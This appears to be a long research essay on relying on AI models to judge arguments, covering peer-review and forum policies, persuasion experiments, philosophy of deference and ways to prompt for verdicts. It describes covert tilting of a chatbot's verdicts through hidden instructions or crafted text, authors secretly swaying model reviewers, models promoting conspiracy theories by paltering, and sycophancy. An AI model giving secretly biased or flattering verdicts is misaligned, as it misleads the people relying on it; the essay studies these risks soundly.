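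Journals and funders are mostly more cautious. Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* that the publisher Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the wording and structure of a report they wrote themselves, but tells them not to share unpublished manuscripts with AI tools. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, barred their reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications. Both rules protect confidentiality, so they would still apply even if models became excellent judges, unless the models ran on systems the publisher or funder trusted.

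PREreview, a site where anyone can publish a review of a paper that hasn't yet been through a journal, has no confidential manuscripts to protect but still expects people to write the reviews. Sansing (2026) says in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site found reviews that seemed to be AI-written but had no disclosure, and that some reviewers who did disclose their use of AI were publishing many reviews very quickly. The site is now expanding its policy to make AI use clear without punishing people for it.

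*AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that some authors have also tried to secretly influence model reviewers.

### Forums that screen out AI writing

LessWrong checks who wrote a post before anyone considers whether it is good. In early 2026, the forum told new authors in rejection notices that it didn't accept work a language model had generated, co-written or heavily assisted. By one user's count, moderators made only about a dozen of these rejections by hand in six months, and detection software made nearly all the others. The moderators were also planning to require a label on model-written text, even when a person had guided the work closely.

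The moderators defend their rule by inviting critics to read the public list of rejected posts and say whether the forum would be better with those posts on it. They also think the rule does little harm. If somebody does get a valuable result from a model, an expert can check it and either write it up or vouch for it, which is little work compared with producing the result. They based their argument on the models of early 2026, and it becomes harder to defend as models do more good research with less help.

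The forum rejected one author's post because AI helped write it. The author replied that the moderators had judged who wrote the post and ignored its argument, and that if the argument was wrong, they should show why. The author also suggested a separate track for AI-assisted posts. Another critic of the policy said that people who use models well now have to do good research and then persuade readers to look at something with an AI label. This critic argued that only the quality of the research should count, and that the forum should improve its filter for bad content instead of asking where the content came from.

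Both sides have a point, and the disagreement is largely about moderators' time. Suppose the 1,000 arguments in the worked example are model-written submissions, and a moderator needs 15 minutes to judge each one. Judging them all would take 250 hours, or 12.5 hours for every good post found, and few volunteers would do it. One author can reasonably ask a moderator to "show why it's wrong", but moderators can't do that for every submission when a model can produce another in under a minute.

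If moderators first ran the submissions through the example's filter, they would have 114 posts to read. That would take 28.5 hours, or about 1.8 hours for each of the 16 good posts among them. Filtering by content could make the critics' proposal practical, while a ban on AI writing would discard all 20 good posts. But the proposal depends on the filter being as accurate as the example's and on some of the submissions being good, and nobody has published a figure for either. If only one submission in 1,000 were good, moderators would spend about 25 hours reading the posts that passed, for an 80% chance of finding it.

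An AI label can also help moderators judge whether the person posting an argument has thought about it, which the text doesn't show. People who write out an argument have usually thought about it, but they can post a model's essay without reading it. *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a pledge for academic reviewers, makes this argument about papers. Its signatories decline to review a paper if its prose seems mostly AI-generated, because they have less reason to assume that the authors chose its claims and would defend them. They don't say such papers should be rejected, and they accept that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were.

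AI use will probably become a less reliable basis for filtering, because authors who hide it well will get past the detector, while a careful researcher who admits to it will not. The rule then favours concealment, which is the opposite of what the moderators want.

### Compared with human gatekeepers

Human gatekeepers also have serious faults. Those King and Worthington list for peer review include long delays, bias for and against particular authors and topics, failure to notice major errors, and low agreement between reviewers. They also found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct. Models may favour authors from famous universities, but human reviewers who can see authors' names may do so too.

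Outsiders often can't get a human gatekeeper to consider their work. An editor may turn down an unknown author after reading one paragraph, and a professor may not open the email. A chatbot will go through the whole argument at any hour, for almost nothing. That can help the author find mistakes, but the author still needs people to read the argument. The chatbot's praise will help with that only if those people care about its assessment.

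A community can lose more good ideas by replacing many mediocre judges with one good one, because judges who disagree give each idea several chances. The low agreement that Guo found between reviewers makes any single decision partly random, but it also means that a good paper rejected by one journal has a reasonable chance at the next. Suppose five editors are clearly worse than the filter in the worked example and each passes only 60% of good arguments. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five reject a good argument about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If everyone uses the better filter instead, the community loses 20% of good arguments.

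The 1% figure is too low because human editors' errors are correlated as well. Editors in one field often trained in the same places and follow the same fashions, and if all five ignore unknown authors, an outsider gains nothing by trying more than one. An author who waits four months for each decision also needs 20 months to hear from all five editors, while someone can ask five chatbots in an afternoon. Using people and models together could work better than either alone if they tend to miss different things, as the reviewers at AAAI thought they did.

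A community that relies on a filter can check it by reading some of what it rejects. In the worked example, the filter rejects 886 arguments, 4 of them good. A moderator who read 100 of the rejected arguments, chosen at random, would probably find none of the four, and would have to read about 220 to find one on average. At 15 minutes each, that would take 55 hours. Few communities will do this, so a shared filter could keep rejecting one good argument in five for years without anyone noticing.

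## Could trusted verdicts be used to persuade people?

A shared filter can miss good arguments by accident, but someone could also make it reject arguments they dislike. For example, a company that sells toll cameras might want the public to support a congestion charge. It could build a chatbot that argues for the charge with anyone who will talk to it. Or it could bias a chatbot that readers already trust, so that it calls other people's posts for the charge strong and posts against it not worth reading.

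Researchers have run experiments with thousands of people to test whether language models can persuade by arguing for a view. They have hardly tested whether a model can change what people believe by giving biased verdicts about which arguments deserve attention, so the case for worrying about this relies on indirect evidence from other experiments.

### Models that argue for a view

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

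People who talked to an AI moved about 13 or 14 points further towards its side than people who chatted about a neutral topic. Ordinary members of the public moved their partners 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and the best performers from an online persuasion tournament 7.2. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and they moved their partners 8.3 points. After coaching that included practice against the AI, the 43 who returned moved their partners 9.7 points.

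In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far people moved, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%.

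It is less clear why making more claims persuades people. They may have judged each claim as it came, or a longer list may have been more likely to include one they found convincing. In either case, they were weighing the reasons. They may instead have taken the length of the list as a sign that the case must be strong, which is closer to deferring. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart.

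Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who thinks that people's response to facts is "good news for human reasonableness". That would be more reassuring if people could tell which claims were true. In these conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied.

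Most of the persuasion also wore off. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

#### Arguing for something false

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an advocate is more persuasive when arguing for the truth. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. Automatic fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

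| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points out of 100) | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

On average, the models raised belief about as well as they lowered it, unless they were told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. That instruction cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left the debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it failed to, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, although it had no such instruction and was even allowed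 to invent evidence. People who talked to it believed the theories 14 points less afterward.

Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, models that argued for a theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A model can mislead by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out the context, which is called paltering. A judge that recognizes good posts from only one side misleads in much the same way.

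In the experiments with unconstrained GPT-4o, people rated the model that promoted the theory as no more biased than the one that debunked it. The more people trusted AI beforehand, the more the models persuaded them in either direction, although frequent users were harder to persuade.

### What a tilted judge would need

The camera company can persuade people through a judge only if it can bias the judge's verdicts. Readers must also consult the judge, follow its verdicts, and not hear the rejected side elsewhere.

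People consult models about whether claims are true, but nobody has counted how many ask them which arguments to read. There is better evidence that people would follow the answer. In experiments, people shifted their views towards wrong verdicts from fact-checking chatbots, even politically slanted ones, and often copied faulty answers to puzzles. But none of these experiments recorded whether people stopped reading an argument because a model had dismissed it.

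The hardest part to judge is whether readers would miss the other side. After Costello and colleagues had misled people, they used a second AI conversation to admit the deception and rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. So a misled person can recover quickly, at least if someone corrects them immediately and tells them it is a correction. In a public dispute, opponents of the charge will supply plenty of corrections, but a reader who asks the same judge whether each one deserves attention may never read any of them.

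A judge also works differently from the advocates in these experiments. Advocates benefited from supplying dozens of claims, but a verdict such as "the seventh post is weak" contains only one, so if it persuades people, it must be because they trust the judge. The effect may also last differently, because people gradually return to their old opinions after an argument, but someone who skipped a post because of a verdict still hasn't read it after forgetting the verdict.

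#### How much could a small tilt do?

Suppose there are ten equally good posts on each side of the congestion debate, and the reader has time for about ten in total. A fair judge passes half the posts on each side, so the reader typically gets five of each. A tilted judge passes 60% of the posts for the charge and 40% of those against it, so the reader typically gets six and four.

The reader starts undecided, and each post multiplies the odds in favour of its own side by 1.5. Five posts on each side leave the odds even. Six posts for the charge and four against it multiply the odds in its favour by 1.5² = 2.25, which makes the reader 69% sure that the charge is a good idea.

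This reader deferred to the judge about which posts to open, then weighed the reasons in each one. Careful reading doesn't help, because nothing is wrong with the six posts and the judge can cite a real flaw in every post it rejects. The reader would also have trouble noticing the tilt. If a fair judge chose among equally good posts as randomly as a coin toss, there would still be a gap of two or more posts between the sides about half the time. Someone testing the judge would need about 100 posts from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the tilt.

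The numbers are invented, and real readers don't update so neatly. A reader who suspected a tilt would also discount the imbalance.

### Do people argue back?

When people disagree with another person, they usually reply, and while replying they think of reasons for their own view. They seem to do this less with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino and his co-author Jung told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's view.

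Participants who believed they were talking to an AI used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said this was because it can't really hold an opinion or because its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind and so don't bother to argue when they think they can't. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, participants argued more and the AI's advantage in changing minds shrank.

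Something similar could happen with verdicts. If a colleague calls the seventh post weak, the reader might answer, "But what about the bus times?", and so think of a reason to open the post. A reader who thinks a chatbot's verdict is fixed has less reason to answer, so may never think of the bus times.

But many verdicts don't start a conversation. The reader gets an answer and moves on to the next post. When Tomaino and Jung gave people a message they couldn't reply to, the AI lost its advantage over the supposed human. So a one-line verdict from a chatbot might influence the reader no more than one from a colleague. Participants also had a position to defend, whereas someone using a chatbot to choose what to read may not have one yet.

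Other experiments found no advantage for AI even in conversation. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which talking with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people knew it was an AI. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people discussed or read about civil policy in Hebrew, and they adopted a language model's views about as readily as a person's. The effect Tomaino describes may depend on the topic, since people might argue as hard as they can about a conspiracy theory or a policy whether they are talking to a person or an AI.

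Many models give way when users push back, so people are also often wrong to believe that a chatbot can't be persuaded. If they learn this from experience, they may start arguing more, but they could also learn that arguing doesn't work. MIT Sloan reports that when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's suggestions on a business case, it defended its original answer harder the more they pressed.

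### Who could tilt the judge?

The company that owns the model has the most control. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could favour one side of a dispute by deciding which positions their models will argue for. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories shows that a model's built-in behaviour can override a user's instructions. Most people would welcome that refusal, but the owner could also make a model slightly stricter with arguments for regulating AI companies, and each harsh verdict would look like ordinary criticism.

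Owning a popular chatbot matters more for influencing people through verdicts than through advocacy. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* quotes researchers who warn that even groups with little computing power might train highly persuasive models. The camera company could therefore train a model to argue its case, but a model's verdicts influence readers only if they already consult it, and most readers consult one of a few companies' chatbots.

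Platforms can also bias verdicts by choosing what to display and how to label it. In Lu's experiments, people were more open to opposing arguments that carried an AI label. Lu suggested to Stanford that social media companies could attribute balanced information to AI so that users read it less defensively. A company acting in bad faith could put the same label on a one-sided selection.

Anyone who writes a chatbot's instructions can bias it without retraining the model. Many businesses run chatbots on another company's model and add instructions that users never see. The experiments by Costello and colleagues show how much a few sentences can change a model's behavior. The accuracy instruction removed most of GPT-4o's ability to mislead, and ordinary instructions were enough to make Claude, Gemini and Grok promote conspiracy theories. However, those models were openly instructed to persuade.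 Nobody has tested how readily a leading model would follow an instruction to grade one side's essays more harshly while appearing neutral.

People who control neither the model nor its instructions can still write the text it reads. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (Bozdag, 2026) reports that models change how much they agree with a claim after reading persuasive text, and that they shift further over several turns of conversation. Models acting as judges in legal cases also changed their verdicts when they received an argument for the other side. A good argument is a reason to change a verdict, but text could also persuade a model without being a better argument. *LLM Wardens* (2026) cites research showing that models and people differ considerably in which messages persuade them, so a writer may be able to sway a model with features that a human reader would ignore.

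The camera company could run fifty drafts of an article through a popular chatbot and publish the one it rates highest. Readers who then asked the chatbot themselves, honestly and in a fresh conversation, would still get the verdict the company wanted. This would bias the chatbot's verdict only on the company's own article, while an owner or platform could bias its verdicts on every argument on the subject.

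### Could a good judge protect readers?

A model could also make readers harder to mislead. Nobody can check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, but a model with web search can. Costello and colleagues used a Perplexity model to rate the accuracy of 95,707 statements. GPT-4o also appeared able to identify which of its own claims were doubtful, because instructing it to be accurate cut its share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9% when it argued for conspiracy theories.

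Several groups are trying to use this ability to protect people. *LLM Wardens* proposes a separate model that monitors a conversation and helps the user resist manipulation by the chatbot. *AI Watchdog* (2026) and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) present interfaces for exposing manipulative tactics. A simpler protection is the short warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) that models can sound confident without being accurate and that someone may have prompted the models to persuade. One version also told people which side the AI had instructions to favour, which the camera company would be unlikely to disclose.

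Such tools are easier to build against an advocate than against a judge, because an advocate's false claims are in the conversation, where a second model can find them. A biased judge may say nothing false, and the evidence of its bias is spread across the posts it rejected and the standards it applied to other people's posts. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the psychologist Jacob Teeny, who warns that a person could ask a chatbot an ordinary question about dinner and still be steered towards a candidate. The same could happen when someone asks for something to read.

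A protector also makes judgments, so somebody could bias it too. If the same company makes both models, its interests may affect both, and even a second model that nobody has deliberately biased may share the first one's errors. The protection is most useful when the two models have different owners and the second one is given the original posts as well as the verdicts.

#### Telling fair influence from unfair

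Changing someone's mind isn't wrong in itself, so a protector also needs to know what to protect readers from. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. That distinction works for most arguments, but a biased judge doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it can show readers six posts full of reasons to inspect while deceiving them about the posts it left out.

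*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard for judging how a model changes people's views that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. It relies on deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens give their views, study balanced material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and give their views again. If people accept this as a fair way to change minds, researchers can compare the changes it produces with those a model produces.

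The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Most discussed policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, 65 in all. The models weren't told to persuade anyone. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations, but this pattern didn't appear among people who talked to the same models about travel.

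The resemblance was incomplete, because the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain this, since a chatbot may disagree with people less than their political opponents would, but they didn't test the idea. They also note that people can reach the same opinion in different ways, and that the experts who prepare the material for a deliberative poll have to choose what to include, which makes those experts gatekeepers too.

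Researchers could apply the same standard to verdicts by letting people choose their reading with a chatbot's help and comparing the resulting changes of opinion with those in a deliberative poll on the same questions. Similar results overall wouldn't rule out bias, because a chatbot that was fair on 64 proposals and biased on one would still score well. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and consider those that benefit the company that made the model especially worrying.

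## When is it reasonable to rely on a model's verdict, and how should one ask for it?

The reader with the twenty posts can't check every verdict without reading all twenty. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight people should give a source that knows more than they do. Their disagreement helps show when a reader may let a chatbot decide what to read.

### Should a better judge's word replace one's own reasons?

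In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) defends a very deferential answer. If a patient judges a doctor more likely to be right about whether a rash is infectious, the doctor's word should replace the patient's own reasons on that question. Philosophers call this preemption. The patient can still use those reasons on other questions, but shouldn't weigh them against the doctor's judgment on this one.

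The main argument for preemption, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is about track records. Suppose a chatbot judges 80% of posts correctly and the reader judges 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chatbot is right 73% of the time. A reader who usually follows the chatbot but sometimes overrules it will therefore do worse than 80%, unless they can tell which verdicts to overrule.

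Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects preemption. One of her objections concerns absurd advice, such as a doctor telling a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski replies that the patient can then stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with other things they know, which is already weighing reasons. She also argues that people who weigh reasons can match an authority's record by giving its word enough weight to outweigh their other reasons every time, and can beat it by making exceptions when they know the authority is wrong.

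Overruling the chatbot helps only if the reader can tell when their own judgment is more reliable. Suppose the reader plans bus routes for a living, two of the twenty posts are about bus timetables, and the reader judges such posts correctly 95% of the time. Overruling the chatbot on those two raises the reader's expected accuracy from 80% to 81.5%. But if the reader merely feels like an expert and judges those posts correctly 60% of the time, expected accuracy falls to 78%. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower form of preemption by pointing out that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little about the subject.

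Hexsel still lets laypeople use their own evidence if they have reason to think the expert ignored it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, prefers weighing to preemption but makes the same exception for AI. Lange also thinks users should withhold deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, or if a comparably reliable source disagrees, and should otherwise defer. So both Hexsel and Lange would let the reader overrule a verdict on the seventh post after learning that the street was closed for roadworks, which the chatbot had no way of knowing. Lange's condition about validated domains is harder to meet, since nobody has validated the leading chatbots as judges of policy essays.

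A reader who hasn't opened a post has few reasons of their own for a verdict to replace. Lackey also objects that people who always follow an authority stop gathering evidence, so they have little to go on if they later lose faith in it. That objection matters more here. A reader who stops trusting a chatbot after a year can't easily work out which of its rejections were mistakes, because they never read the rejected posts.

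Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, like expert witnesses whose evidence a jury weighs. An adviser has to be reliable and explain the matter well enough for the listener to judge it. This suggests asking a chatbot for objections that the reader can check.

### What if the reader can examine the argument?

Fire causes smoke, and smoke sets off an alarm. Someone who hears the alarm has reason to suspect a fire, but the alarm adds almost nothing if they can already see the smoke. In symbols, P(fire | smoke, alarm) = P(fire | smoke). Statisticians say that the smoke screens off the alarm.

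Arguments can screen off authority. If a claim's truth gives rise to good arguments, and experts believe the claim because of those arguments, someone who fully understands the arguments has little left to learn from the experts' belief. A chatbot's verdict on a post is therefore most useful to someone who hasn't read it and least useful to someone who has read and understood it.

Full understanding is a demanding condition, though. The post may leave out evidence that an expert knows about, or one of its steps may take decades of experience to judge. A chatbot can sometimes reduce how much the reader has to take on trust. If its objection is that the seventh post relies on one city, the reader can check this in the post, and then it doesn't matter who raised it.

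Some people can follow an argument without being able to tell whether it is good. Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes its author's experience of reading Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world. Velikovsky's books seemed obviously correct, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the replies to the rebuttals. The author went on to read other fringe theorists, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. At least some of them had to be wrong, so the author stopped trusting their own judgment of ancient history and deferred to the archaeologists.

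Probability theory supports this. Suppose a reader gives an unorthodox theory a 5% chance of being true, and 90% of true theories of this kind would convince them. If 90% of the false ones would convince them too, being convinced is no evidence for the theory, and the chance stays at 5%. If only 30% of the false ones would, the chance rises to about 14%.

The essay acknowledges a drawback to refusing to be moved by arguments, since people who never learned this caution are the ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. Its author still trusts their own reasoning in most other fields. A chatbot could help in the remaining fields, but only if it can tell good arguments from bad ones where the reader can't. The reader could test this by giving it the best cases for several incompatible theories, each in a separate conversation. If its verdict is always that the theory is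 probably true, it is no better a judge of the subject than the reader.

#### Declining to engage

One philosopher argues that people may sometimes dismiss an argument even if every step seems right and they can't find the flaw. If they know the conclusion is false, they know the argument is misleading and should give it no weight. Beginners are in a better position to dismiss an argument this way than experts are. They often miss flaws, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

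A critic replies that a beginner's sense that something is obviously false is unreliable too, because it comes from the same lack of training. The critic would still let a beginner dismiss a tobacco-funded paper denying that smoking causes cancer, on the grounds of the scientific consensus and the authors' conflict of interest. The critic's rule seems safer, because people on both sides of a dispute often think they know the answer, which makes a rule that applies only to those who actually know hard to follow. Hardly anyone could use the critic's rule to dismiss every post against a congestion charge.

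The point about beginners also suggests that a model's failure to find a flaw is informative when the model usually catches flaws. Suppose half of the arguments of some kind are flawed, and a model objects to 90% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones. If it finds nothing wrong with an argument, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 50% to about 90%. If a beginner who objects to 20% of the flawed arguments and 5% of the sound ones finds nothing wrong, the chance rises only to about 54%.

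### Who is left after the third round?

Defenders of an unusual view often say that most people who have studied it closely accept it. The economist Philip Trammell, quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), explains why this can be true even of a false view. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who find it weak leave. The rest raise objections and hear a second round, and so on. The later arguments reach only people the earlier ones persuaded.

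Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of three rounds of argument for a view, and only those who find a round convincing go on to the next. A hundred of them are sympathetic and find any given round convincing 90% of the time, while the other 900 do so 20% of the time. After the first round, 270 continue, and 117 reach the third. About 80 of those 117 find it convincing, so 68% of the people who have heard the whole case accept it. If all 1,000 had heard all three rounds, only 8% would have found every round convincing. These percentages are the same whether or not the view is true.

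Trammell adds that believers can also feel secure because most people may reject each objection to their case, even if few accept the whole case. Suppose a case has ten steps and each person has an independent 85% chance of accepting each one. Only about 20% of people accept all ten, but whichever step a sceptic rejects, about 85% think the sceptic is wrong about it.

The critics' objections can still be informative. In the comments on the post, Raemon says that replies from people who disputed the risks of AI helped change his mind, because they didn't address the main points. Noosphere89 agrees that this is some evidence but thinks selection limits how much anyone can learn from it. Another exchange quoted there compares some movements to email scams, whose implausible opening drives away the people most likely to cause trouble later. A movement that makes one absurd claim early on may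 face few good criticisms of its other claims, because its best critics have already left.

Now suppose that all 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the first round instead of reading it. If the chatbot tells everyone to stop, nobody hears the later arguments, even if they are much better than the first. If it tells everyone to continue, 270 people reach the third round and 43% of them accept the view, so the audience for the last round is larger and more sceptical than before. But selection gets worse if the chatbot tells people what they would like to hear. If it encourages all the sympathetic people to continue and only a tenth of the others, 78% of those who reach the third round accept the view.

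A model could also reduce the problem, because it can process all three rounds, whereas a person may get fed up after the first. So it is better to give the model the whole case, including the replies to critics, than just the opening. This may not remove the selection effect completely, because models learn from what people have written, and most of the detailed writing about an obscure view probably comes from the people who stayed.

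### Is a chatbot's verdict evidence at all?

A colleague who calls the seventh post weak is giving testimony. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that a model's output can't be testimony. When a person asserts something, others can ask what they meant, trace the claim to its source, and trust the person less if it turns out to be false. No one's reputation depends in this way on whether a model's sentence is true. The essay is mainly about people who publish a model's text as if a person had written it, but the objection also applies to someone who posts a chatbot's verdict to settle a dispute.

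Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that testimony requires knowledge and sincerity, and that chatbots have neither because they don't have beliefs in the usual sense. The usual ways of vetting a source are also hard to apply to them, because a chatbot can write like a physicist and its reliability varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the latest update. Magnus also says that a chatbot has only a model of what people say and no model of the world. That is hard to reconcile with models now solving physics problems whose solutions nobody had published.

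A model's verdict could be evidence even if it isn't testimony. A thermometer has no beliefs and can't be sincere, but its reading is evidence because it varies with the temperature. According to a review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI system could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

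This reply works only for an instrument that someone has checked. People trust a thermometer because manufacturers test it against known temperatures and because it gives the same reading whoever holds it. Chatbots' verdicts on arguments often vary with who is asking, and few people have tested them against arguments whose quality is already known. Updates are also a problem, because a new version can be far stricter than the last, as Guo's tests of Claude Opus showed.

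Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or action only if people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strict for a private decision about what to read, since people can use a thermometer without anyone vouching for that day's temperature. But it is a good rule for public disputes, where someone who posts "Claude says your argument is weak" should be willing to defend the criticism as their own.

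### When relying on the verdict is reasonable

If a model's verdict works like an instrument's reading, the reader needs evidence that it tracks the quality of arguments. The best evidence is the model's track record on similar arguments. A reader can start building one by judging twenty posts before asking the model about them. If the two agree on sixteen, the true rate of agreement is probably between 56% and 94%. That is enough to rule out coin-tossing but not much else. It also measures only agreement with the reader, who may be wrong.

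The verdict should also stay the same no matter who asks. If the chatbot calls the seventh post strong when its author asks and weak when its critic asks, the reader should ignore the verdict.

The chatbot's mistakes should be independent of the reader's own. In the earlier example, the chatbot was right 80% of the time, the reader was right 60% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, so when they agreed, they were right about 86% of the time. If the chatbot had merely picked up the reader's opinion from the prompt, that figure would have been only 60%. The reader should therefore write down a first impression and keep it out of the prompt.

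Finally, relying on the model's verdict is reasonable only if a good post it rejects is worth less than the time needed to find it. With the filter described earlier, finding one good argument among the rejected ones would take about 55 hours of reading. Most posts about congestion charges aren't worth that much time, partly because other posts make the same points, but an argument that nobody else makes, or one that could change a large decision, may be.

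#### A proof, a policy essay and a moral argument

A mathematical proof comes closest to meeting these conditions. A step's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and experts can show that a model was right or wrong. If somebody has translated the proof into a formal language, a proof-checking program can verify every step, and the reader needs to trust only the program and the translation. Without such a check, a single model's verdict is weaker evidence, since models often disagree about solutions that nobody has verified. If several models find no error, a non-mathematician can reasonably defer to them about whether the proof is correct, which is a separate question from whether it is worth reading.

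A policy essay only partly meets the conditions. The reader can rely on a model with web search to check whether the essay misquotes a figure, and can usually confirm the answer in a few minutes. The model's view of how much an error matters is less reliable, because models that find the same flaw can give very different ratings. Different model versions ranked papers much more consistently than they accepted or rejected them, so the reader would do better to ask which four of the twenty posts to read first than which are strong.

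Moral arguments are the hardest case, because there is no agreed list of correct answers for building a track record. Hexsel thinks laypeople shouldn't simply defer even to philosophers, since most philosophers probably don't have enough true beliefs in their field to count as authorities. Missing a correct argument can also have serious consequences. If an argument that eating meat is seriously wrong is correct, someone who ignores it could keep eating meat for decades.

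Still, deference can be sensible when people know that they are biased. Lackey quotes the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who observes that someone worried about bias in their moral judgment can't rely on further thought to remove it, because that thought may be biased too. A person deciding whether they owe a sibling money might do better to accept a disinterested verdict, but chatbots often side with the person asking. For moral arguments, it is generally better for readers to use the model to find objections and judge the strength of those objections themselves.

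### How to ask

Researchers have measured the faults in models' verdicts much more often than they have tested remedies. The remedies tested most directly are instructions to the model. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, telling a model to put accuracy ahead of agreement raised the share of correct answers that survived repeated challenges by about 22 percentage points, but the share of disputes in which the model cleared both parties fell by only about 5 points. Users also liked the blunter model less.

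Such instructions can also make a model too resistant to correction. Shapira and colleagues gave four leading models prompts that discouraged deference to the user without mentioning other sources. The models then followed both users' suggestions and reliable sources less, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87). A reader who adds "don't just agree with me" should therefore check whether the model still changes its verdict when given a good reason. These tests used multiple-choice questions, so the trade-off may differ for arguments.

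Hiding the author's name from a model has some experimental support. Models' preferences for particular sources weakened when researchers removed names and web addresses. In a separate experiment, telling models to ignore prestige only partly reduced its influence on their recommendations. Neither experiment shows that blind verdicts are more accurate. A model may still recognise the author without a byline, and the name can be useful information. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that knowing a human philosopher wrote a text is some evidence that it deserves attention, because experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not know they have. A reader can limit the name's influence on the model and still use it as evidence by asking for a blind verdict first and looking at the byline afterwards.

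The both-sides test takes one extra prompt. The reader submits the same post in two new conversations, once as its author and once as someone writing a reply to it. Researchers have used the test to measure sycophancy, but apparently haven't studied whether people who run it make better decisions. If posts resembled the quarrels in Naveed and Fain's experiment, the test would expose an unreliable verdict about a quarter of the time. A model can also pass the test by giving the same wrong verdict in both conversations.

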